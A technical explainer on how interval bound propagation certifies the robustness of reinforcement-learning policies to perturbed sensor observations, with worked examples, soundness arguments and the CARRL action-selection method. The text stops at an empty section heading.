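# Certified robustness bounds for neural network policies: how interval bound propagation computes them, and why cached bounds must be recomputed

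## Policies, perturbed observations and what a certificate states

A neural network policy is a neural network that turns an observation, such as sensor readings or the pixels of a game screen, into an action, such as a change of heading, a joint torque or a button press. Observations are never exact, and a small error can change the action. A certified robustness bound is a proof that the action cannot change, or can change only by a limited amount, for any observation within a stated distance of a given one. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is one of the simplest ways to get such a proof. It starts with a range for each input value, computes the resulting ranges layer by layer, and returns a range that contains every output those inputs can produce. This range is guaranteed only for the network used in the calculation, so a stored range can become false when the network changes.

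### A vehicle with noisy sensors

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to steer a simulated robotic vehicle past another moving agent, such as a pedestrian. The vehicle travels at 1 metre per second, and at each step the policy picks one of 11 changes of heading, evenly spaced between −30 and +30 degrees. If the sensors misplace the pedestrian, the policy can steer into the pedestrian's true position because the observation shows it as empty. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the similar case of a car that hits a wall because its GPS position is slightly off. In both cases the error changes only the observation, and the next state still depends on the true current state.

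The vehicle's network estimates, for each of the 11 headings, the total future reward if the vehicle takes that heading now. These estimates are called action values, and the policy takes the heading with the highest one. Networks trained with the deep Q-network algorithm (DQN) work this way. Other training methods produce a network that returns action probabilities, usually as raw scores that a final step converts into probabilities, and the policy samples an action according to them. A third group of methods, which includes deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), trains the network to output the action itself as one or more continuous numbers. The same training method can produce different kinds of output. Networks trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO) can output probabilities over a short list of actions, but in the robot experiments of Zhang and colleagues they output the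 mean of a normal distribution over continuous actions.

The meaning of "the action stays the same" depends on the type of output. If the policy outputs action values, it means that the same action keeps the highest value. A continuous action will almost always shift a little when the observation does, so a useful guarantee limits the size of that shift. If the policy outputs probabilities, two draws from the same observation can give different actions, so a guarantee has to concern the probabilities, or the scores they are computed from, rather than the drawn action.

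### How small an error is enough

*RoAd-RL* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration that crafted observations degrade trained policies, across three training algorithms. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes which direction of change in each input coordinate most degrades the policy's performance and moves every coordinate a small fixed amount in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger version that repeats this in many small steps, returning to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it.

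Small changes to its observations can make a policy fail completely. Zhang and colleagues attacked a DQN policy for the video game Pong by changing each pixel by at most 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is one step of brightness in an ordinary image. The average score fell from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. Under attack, the reward of a DDPG policy that balances an inverted pendulum fell from 1,000 to 92.

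Their results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, show that testing a policy with random noise can overstate its robustness. A standard PPO policy earned a reward of about 3,168 with clean observations and 2,915 with random errors within the permitted limits, but only 734 under the strongest attack within the same limits.

All of these numbers depend on what errors the attacker may introduce. The usual choice is a box, in which every coordinate of the observation may move up or down by at most ε, the perturbation radius, and all coordinates may move at once. A single ε makes sense for pixels, which share a scale, but much less sense for a controller that reads positions, angles and torques, so Everett and colleagues give each sensor its own limit. They suggest taking it from the sensor's datasheet. If the noise is normally distributed with a known standard deviation, an ε of two standard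 deviations covers about 95% of one sensor's readings. Coverage is lower for the whole box. With four independent sensors, for example, all four stay within their limits only about 81% of the time.

Robustness inside one box does not carry over to errors outside it. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that Korkmaz found in 2023 that even the leading robust game-playing agents remained susceptible to perturbations along directions that do not depend on the policy.

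A running system has only the sensor reading, not the true state, so the box is centred on the reading. If the reading is within ε of the true state, a box extending ε around the reading contains the true state. A proof that the policy chooses the same action everywhere in that box therefore shows that it chooses the action it would have taken with perfect sensors.

### The certificate as a statement

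Write x for the observation that arrived, x′ for any other observation in the box, and f(x′; θ) for the output of the network with parameters θ, the weights and biases that training produced. A certificate is a proof of a statement of this form:

> For every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ εᵢ in each coordinate i, the output f(x′; θ) has property P.

For a policy with action values, P would normally be that the action chosen at x, a\*, still scores higher than every other action. The margin over another action is the score of a\* minus that action's score, so P requires every margin to stay above zero. For a policy with continuous actions, P could be that no joint torque changes by more than some tolerance. For a policy that outputs probabilities, it could be that the probability of braking never drops below 0.9.

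A certificate covers every observation x′ in the box, but only one value of the parameters θ. It does not apply to a network that differs from the certified one by even a single training step, because two networks can agree exactly at x and still disagree elsewhere in the box. The observation x is also fixed, so a policy that acts on a new reading needs a new certificate, unless the box of an existing certificate for the same network already contains the new box.

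A claim about every x′ is false if a single x′ violates it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, therefore treat verification as a maximisation problem. For a policy, let M be the maximum, over all x′ in the box, of the highest score among the other actions minus the score of a\*. If M is below zero, a\* has the highest score everywhere in the box and the certificate is true. If M is above zero, some observation in the box changes the policy's action.

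### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack searches the box for a large value of that difference. Every value it finds occurs at a point in the box, so the largest is at most M. If the largest is above zero, the attacker has a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. If it is below zero, M may still be above zero, at a point the search missed.

Gowal and colleagues give an example of this with an image classifier, where the class label corresponds to the action. The network labels a handwritten digit an "eight". They ran PGD for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, with ε = 0.1 on pixels between 0 and 1. This was a strong attack by the usual standards, but the network still labeled the worst image PGD found an "eight". An exhaustive search of the same box found an image that the network labels a "two", so the attack had wrongly suggested that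 the network was robust in that box.

PGD can miss the maximum because it follows the local slope and can settle on a lower peak. Restarts help, but 10 restarts of 200 steps visit only about 2,000 points. The box around a 28-by-28 image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, roughly 10²³⁶, and the maximum need not lie at a corner.

The same paper reports the size of this gap for one network trained for robustness, tested on 10,000 images with ε = 0.3. The error rate under PGD was 6.12%, while the verifier could guarantee only an error rate of at most 8.05%. On the 193 images in between, PGD found no adversarial example, but the verifier did not prove the network safe because it either found a counterexample or ran out of time. These images are a small share of the test set, so PGD gives a reasonable estimate of this network's error rate, but it is no basis for a claim about any single image or any single decision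 of a policy.

People can also deliberately train networks so that PGD fails to find counterexamples that exist. *SoundnessBench* (2024) is a collection of such networks. Its counterexamples are known, so any tool that claims to prove one of the properties they violate has made a mistake.

### Sound, complete and "unknown"

A verifier instead computes a guaranteed upper bound U on M. If U is below zero, so is M, and the certificate follows. *FAME* (2026) gives the two standard terms for judging such a method. A verifier is sound if every property it declares proved holds, and complete if it can prove every property that holds. Neither is much use alone, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete.

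IBP is sound but incomplete. Its U can lie well above M, and when U is positive and M is negative, IBP fails to prove a true statement. For example, suppose a policy has one sensor and two actions, left and right. The score for right is 2 + 10x′ and the score for left is 1.5 + 10x′, with x′ anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. Right wins by exactly 0.5 at every point, so the policy is robust over this range. But the score for right runs from 1 to 3 and the score for left from 0.5 to 2.5, and these ranges overlap. A method that keeps only the two ranges discards the fact that both scores rise and fall together. It cannot rule out a score of 2.5 for left alongside 1 for right, so it must return "unknown".

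Complete methods avoid this, but they can be slow. They compute M exactly, or split the problem into cases until every case has an answer, and the number of cases can grow very quickly. Everett and colleagues note that finding exact output bounds is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on all instances, and they consider it infeasible in real time for many robots. According to *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025), incomplete methods scale better, but their bounds on larger models can be too loose to use. A complete verifier also returns "unknown" when it runs out of time. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) on a yearly contest between verifiers, one tool is described as returning a true or false result for a common class of networks "given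 enough time".

So "unknown" covers very different policies. Zhang and colleagues report the share of a policy's actions that their verifier could guarantee against any attack within ε. The share was zero for both the ordinary Pong policy, which scored −21 under attack, and a Pong policy trained against PGD, which kept its full score of 21. These two results don't show whether the second policy is robust on every frame or only against PGD. A third policy, trained with the verifier's bounds in the objective, also scored 21 under attack, and the verifier certified all of its actions. In RoadRunner, the same training produced a policy that lost no points under attack, but the verifier could certify only 47.5% of its actions.

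Wrong proofs are far worse than missing ones, and the 2025 contest scored tools accordingly. A correct answer earned 10 points, "unknown" earned none, and an incorrect result lost 150. When two tools gave conflicting results, the one that reported a violation had to produce a counterexample, which the organisers then ran through the network. A verifier can also be unsound because of bugs in its code, even if the method it implements is sound. *SoundnessBench* exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, two of which (α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT) later took first and second place in that contest.

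### The frozen model

A certificate for f(x′; θ) is only useful if f is the function that turns readings into actions, and the network is usually only part of that function. Most control policies first normalise the raw observation by subtracting a mean from each coordinate and dividing by a standard deviation. The network processes the result, and a rule then picks the action from the network's output. The frozen model is the whole function from raw observation to action, with the weights, preprocessing and all settings fixed. If the policy draws its action at random, the frozen model outputs the action probabilities instead.

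The meaning of ε depends on the preprocessing. In their robot experiments, Zhang and colleagues apply ε after normalisation, so the 0.075 they use for Hopper is 0.075 standard deviations. For a velocity with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, that is an error of 0.15 metres per second, and a different normaliser would change the physical error. Gowal and colleagues had the same problem when they compared their results with earlier work. The other group had normalised its images differently, which made its values of ε different too, and Gowal and colleagues left those results out of their main comparison.

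The frozen model also includes its arithmetic. A verifier usually analyses an idealised network that uses exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes networks built to exploit this difference, so that they pass verification but misbehave when deployed, and reports that every sound verifier its authors knew of gives wrong results for them. Few people will encounter such a network by accident, but for a certificate to cover the deployed policy, θ must include everything that affects the output: the weights, the normaliser's means and standard deviations, and the number format.

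## How interval bound propagation computes output bounds

IBP keeps a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and computes each layer's bounds from those of the previous layer, using one rule for each type of layer. Many policy networks need only two rules because they alternate between affine layers and activation functions.

### Affine layers

An affine layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Fully connected and convolutional layers both have this form.

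Let l and u be the lists of lower and upper limits on the inputs. Inside the box these limits define, each input can vary independently, so the weighted sum is largest when every term is as large as possible. This happens when inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and inputs with negative weights are at their lower limits. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the rule as adding up the lower limits and the upper limits, after flipping the two ends of any interval that has a negative coefficient.

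Let W⁺ be the matrix W with its negative entries replaced by zero, and W⁻ the matrix W with its positive entries replaced by zero. The rule is then:

> lower limits = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
>
> upper limits = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

LeanDojo's *Verification*, a manual chapter for a library that builds and verifies neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, gives a small example. The input x₁ lies between 0 and 1, the input x₂ lies between −1 and 2, and the output is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5. The lower bound is −3.5, computed with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2. The upper bound is 5.5, computed with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1.

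The second form of the rule describes a box by its centre μ, the midpoint of each interval, and its radius r, half of each interval's width:

> new centre = Wμ + b
>
> new radius = |W|r

Here |W| is the matrix of absolute values of the weights. In LeanDojo's case, the centres are 0.5 and 0.5 and the radii are 0.5 and 1.5. The new centre is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the new radius is 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 4.5, and the interval is again −3.5 to 5.5. The two forms always agree because, when l = μ − r and u = μ + r are substituted into the first form, the terms in μ add up to Wμ and the terms in r add up to plus or minus |W|r.

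*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the same formula for the radius but calls |W|ε the edge length of the new box, when it is half the edge length. A reader who took the term literally and halved |W|ε to get the radius would compute bounds that are too narrow.

For a single affine layer, these limits are exact because some corner of the input box reaches each of them. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) describes IBP as finding the smallest box at each layer that encloses the transformed box from the layer before. But different outputs may reach their limits at different corners, so the new box usually contains combinations of values that no input produces.

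### Activation functions and other operations

ReLU, the most common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. It never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the lower and upper ends of an interval gives the lower and upper bounds of the output. For example, an interval from −1 to 2 becomes 0 to 2. The same rule works for tanh, the sigmoid, and clipping to a fixed range, which many controllers apply to their observations or outputs. For a function that always decreases, the upper end of the input gives the lower bound of the output, and the lower end gives the upper bound.

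*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) points out that an increasing activation function can be bounded using only its values at the interval's two endpoints, while bounding a general activation function means solving a constrained optimisation problem. The endpoint rule can fail for SiLU, which multiplies x by the sigmoid of x. SiLU is about −0.24 at x = −2 and 0 at x = 0, but it falls to about −0.28 near x = −1.28. On the interval from −2 to 0, the endpoint rule would therefore give a lower bound of about −0.24, which is too high. A correct rule has to check whether the function's minimum lies inside the interval.

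Multiplication needs its own rule when both factors depend on the observation, as they do in attention layers and in recurrent policies, where one part of the network scales another. The lower and upper bounds are the smallest and largest of the four products of the intervals' endpoints. Lattice Land's *Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation*, a set of lecture slides, uses the intervals from −3 to 5 and from 2 to 4. The four products are −6, −12, 10 and 20, so the result runs from −12 to 20. For division, the divisor's interval must also exclude zero, because otherwise the quotient has no finite bounds.

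A rule only has to return an interval that contains every value the operation can produce. For a sine function, a verifier could always return −1 to 1, which would be correct but often wider than necessary.

### Why the final box contains every output

We can prove that IBP is sound by induction over the layers. Let B₀ be the input box, and let Bₖ be the box that IBP computes for layer k from Bₖ₋₁. For any observation x′ in B₀, let z₀ = x′, and let zₖ be the value of layer k when the network runs on x′. The claim is that zₖ lies in Bₖ for every layer k.

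The claim holds at the start because x′ lies in B₀. Now suppose it holds for layer k − 1, so zₖ₋₁ lies in Bₖ₋₁. The rule for layer k returns a box Bₖ containing every value the layer can produce from points in Bₖ₋₁, so Bₖ contains zₖ, the value the layer produces from zₖ₋₁. The same argument applies to each layer through the last. Since x′ can be any observation in B₀, the final box contains the network's output for all of them.

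The argument depends on every rule being correct, and the rule for subtraction is easy to get wrong. If one interval runs from −3 to 5 and a second from 2 to 4, the smallest difference is −3 − 4 = −7 and the largest is 5 − 2 = 3. The rule in Lattice Land's slides is to subtract lower end from lower end and upper end from upper end. This gives −5 to 1, which leaves out possible differences such as −7. A verifier using that rule could declare false statements proved, even if the rest of its code were correct. The error would arise whenever it subtracted one action's score from another's.

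*TorchLean* (2026), the paper behind the library that LeanDojo's manual describes, states the soundness result as a theorem that Lean checks mechanically. The theorem covers networks with branches as well as chains of layers. Its proof uses induction over the nodes, ordered so that each comes after the nodes it takes input from. One of the theorem's opening conditions is to "fix a parameter store", meaning one set of weights and biases, which is used to compute both a node's value and its box. If the values came from one set of weights and the boxes from another, the induction would fail at the first layer where the two sets differed, because nothing would guarantee that the layer's value lies in its box.

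The theorem also applies only to operations with a proved local rule. According to LeanDojo, these include linear layers, addition, multiplication, ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. Some of the library's other rules are heuristics, which the manual marks as not guaranteed to enclose the true values. The program still prints bounds for a network that needs these rules, but those bounds are not proven.

Setting ε to zero gives a quick test of an IBP implementation, because the bounds should then equal the network's ordinary output. *Verified SHAP* (2026) notes that the bound propagation methods it considers return a single value when the input box is a single point. The test detects a wrong bias or a missing layer, but not an error in the radius, such as using W where the formula needs |W|, because every radius is zero.

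The proof above assumes exact arithmetic, but on a computer the interval calculation also has to round. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes the usual precaution of rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up.

### Cost

At each affine layer, an ordinary forward pass multiplies once by W, while the centre-and-radius form of IBP multiplies by both W and |W|. Gowal and colleagues therefore estimate that IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes. The form with W⁺ and W⁻ needs four matrix products if the code computes each one separately. Activation functions are simpler to handle with lower and upper limits, so Gowal and colleagues switch between the two descriptions at each layer. Switching adds a little computation, but affine layers take up most of the computing time.

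When they trained a small network on handwritten digits, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with standard training and 3.5 seconds with IBP included. Training against a seven-step PGD attack took 8.5 seconds, and an earlier method from Wong and colleagues that also trains with proved bounds took 2 minutes. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks IBP as the fastest and loosest of the main bound propagation methods.

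Certifying one of a policy's decisions therefore takes about as much computation as making two more. By comparison, the PGD attack that missed the "two" earlier needed about 2,000 forward passes and as many backward passes.

Interval bound propagation needs both passes, because the centres after a ReLU can't be taken from the ordinary run of the network. If a pre-activation lies between −0.1 and 0.3, its centre is 0.1, and ReLU of 0.1 is 0.1. But the interval after the ReLU runs from 0 to 0.3, so its centre is 0.15.

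If every weight in a network is positive or zero and every activation function is increasing, each layer's lower limits depend only on the previous layer's lower limits, and its upper limits only on the previous layer's upper limits. The two passes of IBP are then ordinary runs of the network, one on the lowest corner of the box and one on the highest. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) builds networks from parts whose weights have restricted signs, and uses induction over layers to show that IBP works this way on each part. The range for each part is then exact, because the part takes both end values.

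### A policy with two actions

Take a policy with two sensors and two actions, A and B. It receives the observation (1.0, 0.5), and each sensor may be off by at most ε = 0.1. The first input x₁ therefore lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the second input x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.

The network has two hidden neurons, whose pre-activations are

> x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1.4.

A ReLU turns these into h₁ and h₂, and the last layer computes the two scores:

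> A = 2h₁ + h₂
>
> B = h₁ + h₂ + 0.2

At the observation itself, the pre-activations are 0.5 and 0.1, so h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.1. The scores are A = 1.1 and B = 0.8, so the policy takes action A with a margin of 0.3. Certifying this choice requires showing that A scores higher than B everywhere in the box.

The input centres are 1.0 and 0.5, and both radii are 0.1. The centres of the hidden pre-activations are 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 1.0 + 0.5 − 1.4 = 0.1. Their radii are both 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, because |W| removes the minus sign from the first neuron's weights. The first pre-activation therefore lies in [0.3, 0.7] and the second in [−0.1, 0.3].

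The first interval is entirely positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second contains zero, which makes that neuron an unstable ReLU, and the ReLU raises its lower end to 0. The hidden boxes are:

> h₁ in [0.3, 0.7], h₂ in [0, 0.3]

Both coefficients in each score are positive, so the lower limit of each score uses the lower limits of h₁ and h₂:

> A in [2 × 0.3 + 0, 2 × 0.7 + 0.3] = [0.6, 1.7]
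>
> B in [0.3 + 0 + 0.2, 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.2] = [0.5, 1.2]

The lowest margin these two ranges allow is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. That is below zero, so this calculation proves nothing about the action.

### Merging the last layer with the property

The −0.6 comes from an impossible combination. Score A reaches 0.6 only if h₁ is 0.3 and h₂ is 0, while score B reaches 1.2 only if h₁ is 0.7 and h₂ is 0.3. Both scores depend on the same two hidden neurons, and each neuron can have only one value at once.

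The certificate concerns only the difference between the scores, so there is no need to bound them separately. Subtract the formulas first:

> A − B = (2h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ + h₂ + 0.2) = h₁ − 0.2

Since h₁ lies in [0.3, 0.7], the margin lies in [0.1, 0.5]. It is always positive, so action A is certified for the whole box. The lower limit is exact here because the margin is 0.1 at the corner (0.9, 0.6), where the hidden values are 0.3 and 0.1 and the scores are 0.7 and 0.6.

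Gowal and colleagues call this step eliding the last layer. In general, the last layer computes its scores as Wh + b from the hidden values h, and the property is a weighted sum of the scores with weights c. For the margin of A over B, c is (1, −1). Substituting the formula for the scores into the weighted sum gives a single weighted sum of the hidden values, with coefficients Wᵀc and constant cᵀb, which IBP bounds with the ordinary affine rule. The result is never looser than the one from separate scores, because all the scores must use the same hidden values. Gowal and colleagues found that using the step in training gave a small but consistent improvement, especially for networks with limited capacity.

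A policy with more actions needs one merged sum for each action other than the chosen one, so the vehicle with 11 possible headings needs 10. Merging does not help when the property concerns a single output, such as a limit on one joint's torque, because there is no second output to subtract.

The merge also gives the exact difference in the earlier example with the actions left and right, since (2 + 10x′) − (1.5 + 10x′) simplifies to 0.5 before any interval is computed. LeanDojo's manual uses a similar case to show the advantage of CROWN, a method that keeps linear functions of the input instead of plain intervals. IBP with a merged last layer would do just as well there, but CROWN does better when the lost connection is deeper in the network.

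The two-action policy has such a connection too, because x₂ must be 0.4 for h₁ to be 0.7 but 0.6 for h₂ to be 0.3. Score A therefore can't reach 1.7, and its true maximum in the box is 1.5. Merging the last layer doesn't recover the connection, because IBP has already bounded h₁ and h₂ separately. This doesn't loosen the margin bound here, since h₂ cancels out of the margin, but such losses can build up in deeper networks.

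### Where the method comes from

The rules come from interval arithmetic, which engineers and mathematicians have long used to track measurement and rounding errors. Ramon Moore's book *Interval Analysis* appeared in 1966. *Verified SHAP* treats IBP as another name for interval arithmetic.

The second source is abstract interpretation, a framework that Cousot and Cousot introduced in 1977 for proving facts about computer programs. An analyser runs the program on a description of a whole set of values instead of one value at a time, so each operation needs a rule that returns a description of the results. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) calls such a rule sound if it retains every result possible for its input, a condition the induction requires. Boxes are one of the simplest descriptions, and more elaborate ones also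 record how neurons vary together.

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, used abstract interpretation to train networks that are easier to certify, and compared several kinds of rule that trade speed against precision. Later that year, Gowal and colleagues used the simplest kind, calling it interval bound propagation (IBP). They list their changes as a different training loss, the merged last layer and a gradual training schedule. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) confirms that its "Box domain" is the same as IBP. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for certified training.

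### Where weights and biases enter

Almost every number in the two-action calculation depends on the network's 12 parameters, six in each layer, including the zero biases.

| Step | Result in the example | Parameters used |
|---|---|---|
| Input box | x₁ in [0.9, 1.1], x₂ in [0.4, 0.6] | None |
| Hidden centres | 0.5 and 0.1 | All four first-layer weights and both biases |
| Hidden radii | 0.2 and 0.2 | The absolute values of the four first-layer weights |
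| ReLU | h₁ in [0.3, 0.7], h₂ in [0, 0.3] | None directly |
| Merged last layer | Coefficients 1 and 0, constant −0.2 | All four last-layer weights and both biases |
| Margin | [0.1, 0.5] | The merged coefficients and constant |

A weight affects both the centre and the radius of a box, while a bias affects only the centre. But a bias can change the width of a later box. The second hidden neuron's bias of −1.4 makes its interval span zero, so the ReLU cuts the width from 0.4 to 0.3. With a bias of −1.2, the interval would be [0.1, 0.5], and the ReLU would leave its width at 0.4.

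The example has no observation normaliser. If a policy has one and the box is in raw sensor units, the normaliser acts as an extra affine layer before the network's first layer. It subtracts the mean from each centre, then divides the centre and the radius by the standard deviation.

Some programs store |W|, the split matrices W⁺ and W⁻, or the merged coefficients to avoid computing them for every observation. These also depend on the weights, so they must be recomputed whenever the weights change, even though they are stored outside the network's parameter file.

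The weights can also be intervals. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) gives every weight and bias a lower and an upper limit and uses interval multiplication at each layer, so the resulting bounds hold for every network whose parameters lie within those limits. Ordinary IBP is the special case where every parameter interval has zero width.

Singh and colleagues split such a calculation into a part that depends only on the architecture (the operations, their connections and their sizes) and a part that depends on the numbers. Changing the weights can leave the first part the same, but it changes the coefficients and bounds. They count a connection as part of the architecture even when its weight is zero.

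The zero in the merged last layer removes h₂ from the margin, and with it the three parameters of the second hidden neuron, so only nine of the 12 parameters affect the certified range. That zero occurs because h₂ has a coefficient of exactly 1 in both scores, which the architecture doesn't guarantee. If training changed one of those coefficients to 1.01, all 12 parameters would affect the range.

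## From output bounds to guarantees about actions and episodes

IBP returns a box around a network's outputs, but operators want to know what the machine will do. How to get from output bounds to a guarantee about behavior depends on how the policy turns its outputs into an action.

### Discrete actions

A discrete action is certified only if the lower bound on every margin is positive. A bound of exactly zero is not enough, because it allows a tie.

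If the margin over an action has a positive lower bound, the policy can't take that action anywhere in the box, even when other margins fail. Suppose the vehicle with 11 headings chooses to go straight and eight of its 10 margins have positive lower bounds. The heading it would choose with perfect sensors is then either straight ahead or one of the two that haven't been ruled out. If those two are the neighbouring headings, 6 degrees to either side, the verifier has proved that the sensor error changes the heading by at most 6 degrees.

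### Continuous actions

When the network outputs the action itself, the output box directly bounds the action. Let a be one coordinate of the action at the received observation, and let l and u be its lower and upper limits over the box. The sensor error can change that coordinate by at most the larger of u − a and a − l. Half the width of the interval can be too small a bound, because a may not lie in the middle. For example, if the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.5 and a is 0.2, half the width is 0.2, but the correct bound is 0.3.

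Many controllers pass their last layer through tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, and then scale the result to the motor's limits. IBP applies both steps to the two ends of the interval. Intervals of equal width before the tanh can have very different widths after it. An interval from −0.5 to 0.5 becomes −0.46 to 0.46, while one from 1.5 to 2.5 becomes 0.91 to 0.99. For a motor with a limit of 40 newton-metres, the possible torques span about 37 newton-metres in the first case and about 3 in the second.

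Clipping has a similar effect. If the network's output lies between 0.8 and 1.4 and the software clips it at 1, the action lies between 0.8 and 1. Clipping never moves two numbers further apart, so a bound on the deviation computed before clipping still holds afterward, but it may be much looser than necessary.

### Random policies

When a policy draws one of several discrete actions at random, the softmax function usually converts its scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum. The probability of an action a depends only on its margins:

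> p(a) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ))

Here mⱼ is the margin of a over action j, and the sum covers all the other actions. The probability rises with every margin, so using the margins' lower limits gives a lower limit on p(a), and using their upper limits gives an upper limit. If a policy has only one alternative to braking, guaranteeing that it brakes with probability at least 0.9 requires the margin to stay at or above ln 9, or about 2.2.

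Bounding the margins directly also gives tighter bounds on action probabilities. If the scores in the earlier two-action example were raw scores for a softmax, the merged margin of 0.1 to 0.5 would put the probability of action A between 0.52 and 0.62, while the separate score ranges would only put it between 0.35 and 0.77.

With continuous actions, the network typically outputs the mean of a normal distribution. If the standard deviation σ is fixed and IBP bounds the shift in the mean by Δ, the probability of any event, such as a torque above some limit, changes by at most 2Φ(Δ/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A shift of 0.1σ changes any probability by at most 4 percentage points, while a shift of one σ can change one by 38 points. If σ also depends on the observation, the verifier has to bound σ as well. If the deployed controller uses the mean as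 its action, the rule for continuous actions applies instead.

### The action certification rate

Each of these certificates applies to a single observation. The action certification rate summarises them over a test as the fraction of visited states at which the verifier certifies the action. The 47.5% that Zhang and colleagues reported for RoadRunner is such a rate.

A certified rate is hard to interpret without the perturbation radius, the verifier and, for continuous actions, the permitted deviation. It also depends on which states the policy visited, and an attack during the test can lead the policy to other states. For the states in the test, the rate is a lower bound on the share of actions that are robust, because an incomplete verifier fails to certify some robust actions.

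A high rate does not mean that a policy is good. A vehicle that brakes whatever it observes has a rate of 100%, so the rate should be reported alongside the reward. The rate is also an average. At 99%, a 500-step episode has five uncertified decisions on average, and they may all occur in the seconds when a pedestrian is close.

### Choosing an action when the certificate fails

A vehicle can't stop steering because a verifier returned "unknown". Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use output bounds to choose the action. Their method, CARRL, needs no retraining. It runs on top of a finished DQN policy and does the following at every step:

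1. It receives an observation and draws a box around it that should contain the true state.
2. It computes a lower bound on the action value of each action over that box.
3. It takes the action whose lower bound is highest.

CARRL computes its bounds during operation, for each new reading and from its current weights, so it does not need cached bounds. When the box has zero size, CARRL makes the same choices as the ordinary DQN policy.

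The rule protects against actions that look good only at the received observation. Suppose one action has a value of at most q somewhere in the box, while another has a value above q everywhere in it. In the extended paper on CARRL, Everett and colleagues show that a rule based on the exact worst-case values never picks the first action. CARRL uses bounds instead, so it can still choose differently if the bound on the better action is loose. It always matches the exact rule when the bounds are exact, for example when no ReLU is unstable over the box.

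Both papers use Fast-Lin, a linear relaxation, rather than IBP, although they describe passing interval bounds through the network. Fast-Lin encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. For a pre-activation between l and u, both lines have slope u/(u − l), with the lower one passing through the origin and the upper one reaching zero at l. If the pre-activation runs from −0.1 to 0.3, the slope is 0.75. Combining these lines through all the layers gives a lower bound on each action value that is linear in the observation. The minimum of this bound over a box is its value at the centre minus the sum of each coefficient's absolute value times that coordinate's ε. Lütjens and colleagues cite earlier results in which Fast-Lin came within 10% of the true bound and ran 33 to 14,000 times faster than exact methods.

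CARRL would also work with IBP, because the rule accepts any sound lower bound. It is less clear how much the tightness of the bound affects which action the rule picks. Everett and colleagues replaced Fast-Lin with a slower and tighter linear program in the collision-avoidance task, and the two picked the same action more than 99% of the time for ε below 0.1. The rule only compares actions with each other, so a method that underestimates all their values by a similar amount still ranks them correctly. Everett and colleagues did not run the same comparison with IBP, whose bounds are looser.

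### How much the chosen action can lose

CARRL doesn't prove that its action is the one the policy would take with perfect sensors. It may deliberately take another. What it proves is a limit on the loss. Write s₀ for the unknown true state, a\*\* for the action with the highest value there, and a for the action CARRL chose. Everett and colleagues prove that

> 0 ≤ Q(s₀, a\*\*) − Q(s₀, a) ≤ (highest upper bound of any action) − (lower bound of a)

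The proof relies on the true state lying in the box. The value of a\*\* at s₀ therefore can't exceed the highest upper bound, and the value of a at s₀ can't be less than the lower bound for a.

This limit can be far too pessimistic. In the two-action example, the IBP ranges were 0.6 to 1.7 for A and 0.5 to 1.2 for B. If we treat these as action values, CARRL chooses A and could lose up to 1.7 − 0.6 = 1.1. But the loss is zero if A is the best action, so only the upper bounds of the other actions matter, and the limit falls to 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. The merged margin shows that A always beats B, so the loss is zero.

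The guarantee also assumes that the network has learned the correct optimal action values, which no verifier can check. The bounds enclose the network's estimates, which can be robust even when they are wrong. If all the estimates are within α of the true values, Everett and colleagues suggest widening every bound by α on each side. This leaves the chosen action unchanged but adds 2α to the possible loss. They offer no way to find α for a trained network and describe convergence as a major open problem in deep learning.

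The action values also don't account for the errors that later observations will contain during operation. They estimate the reward from now on, but the network learned them from clean observations. Everett and colleagues call the use of action values a first step towards handling this feedback, and leave attackers who plan several steps ahead to future work.

### CARRL in simulation

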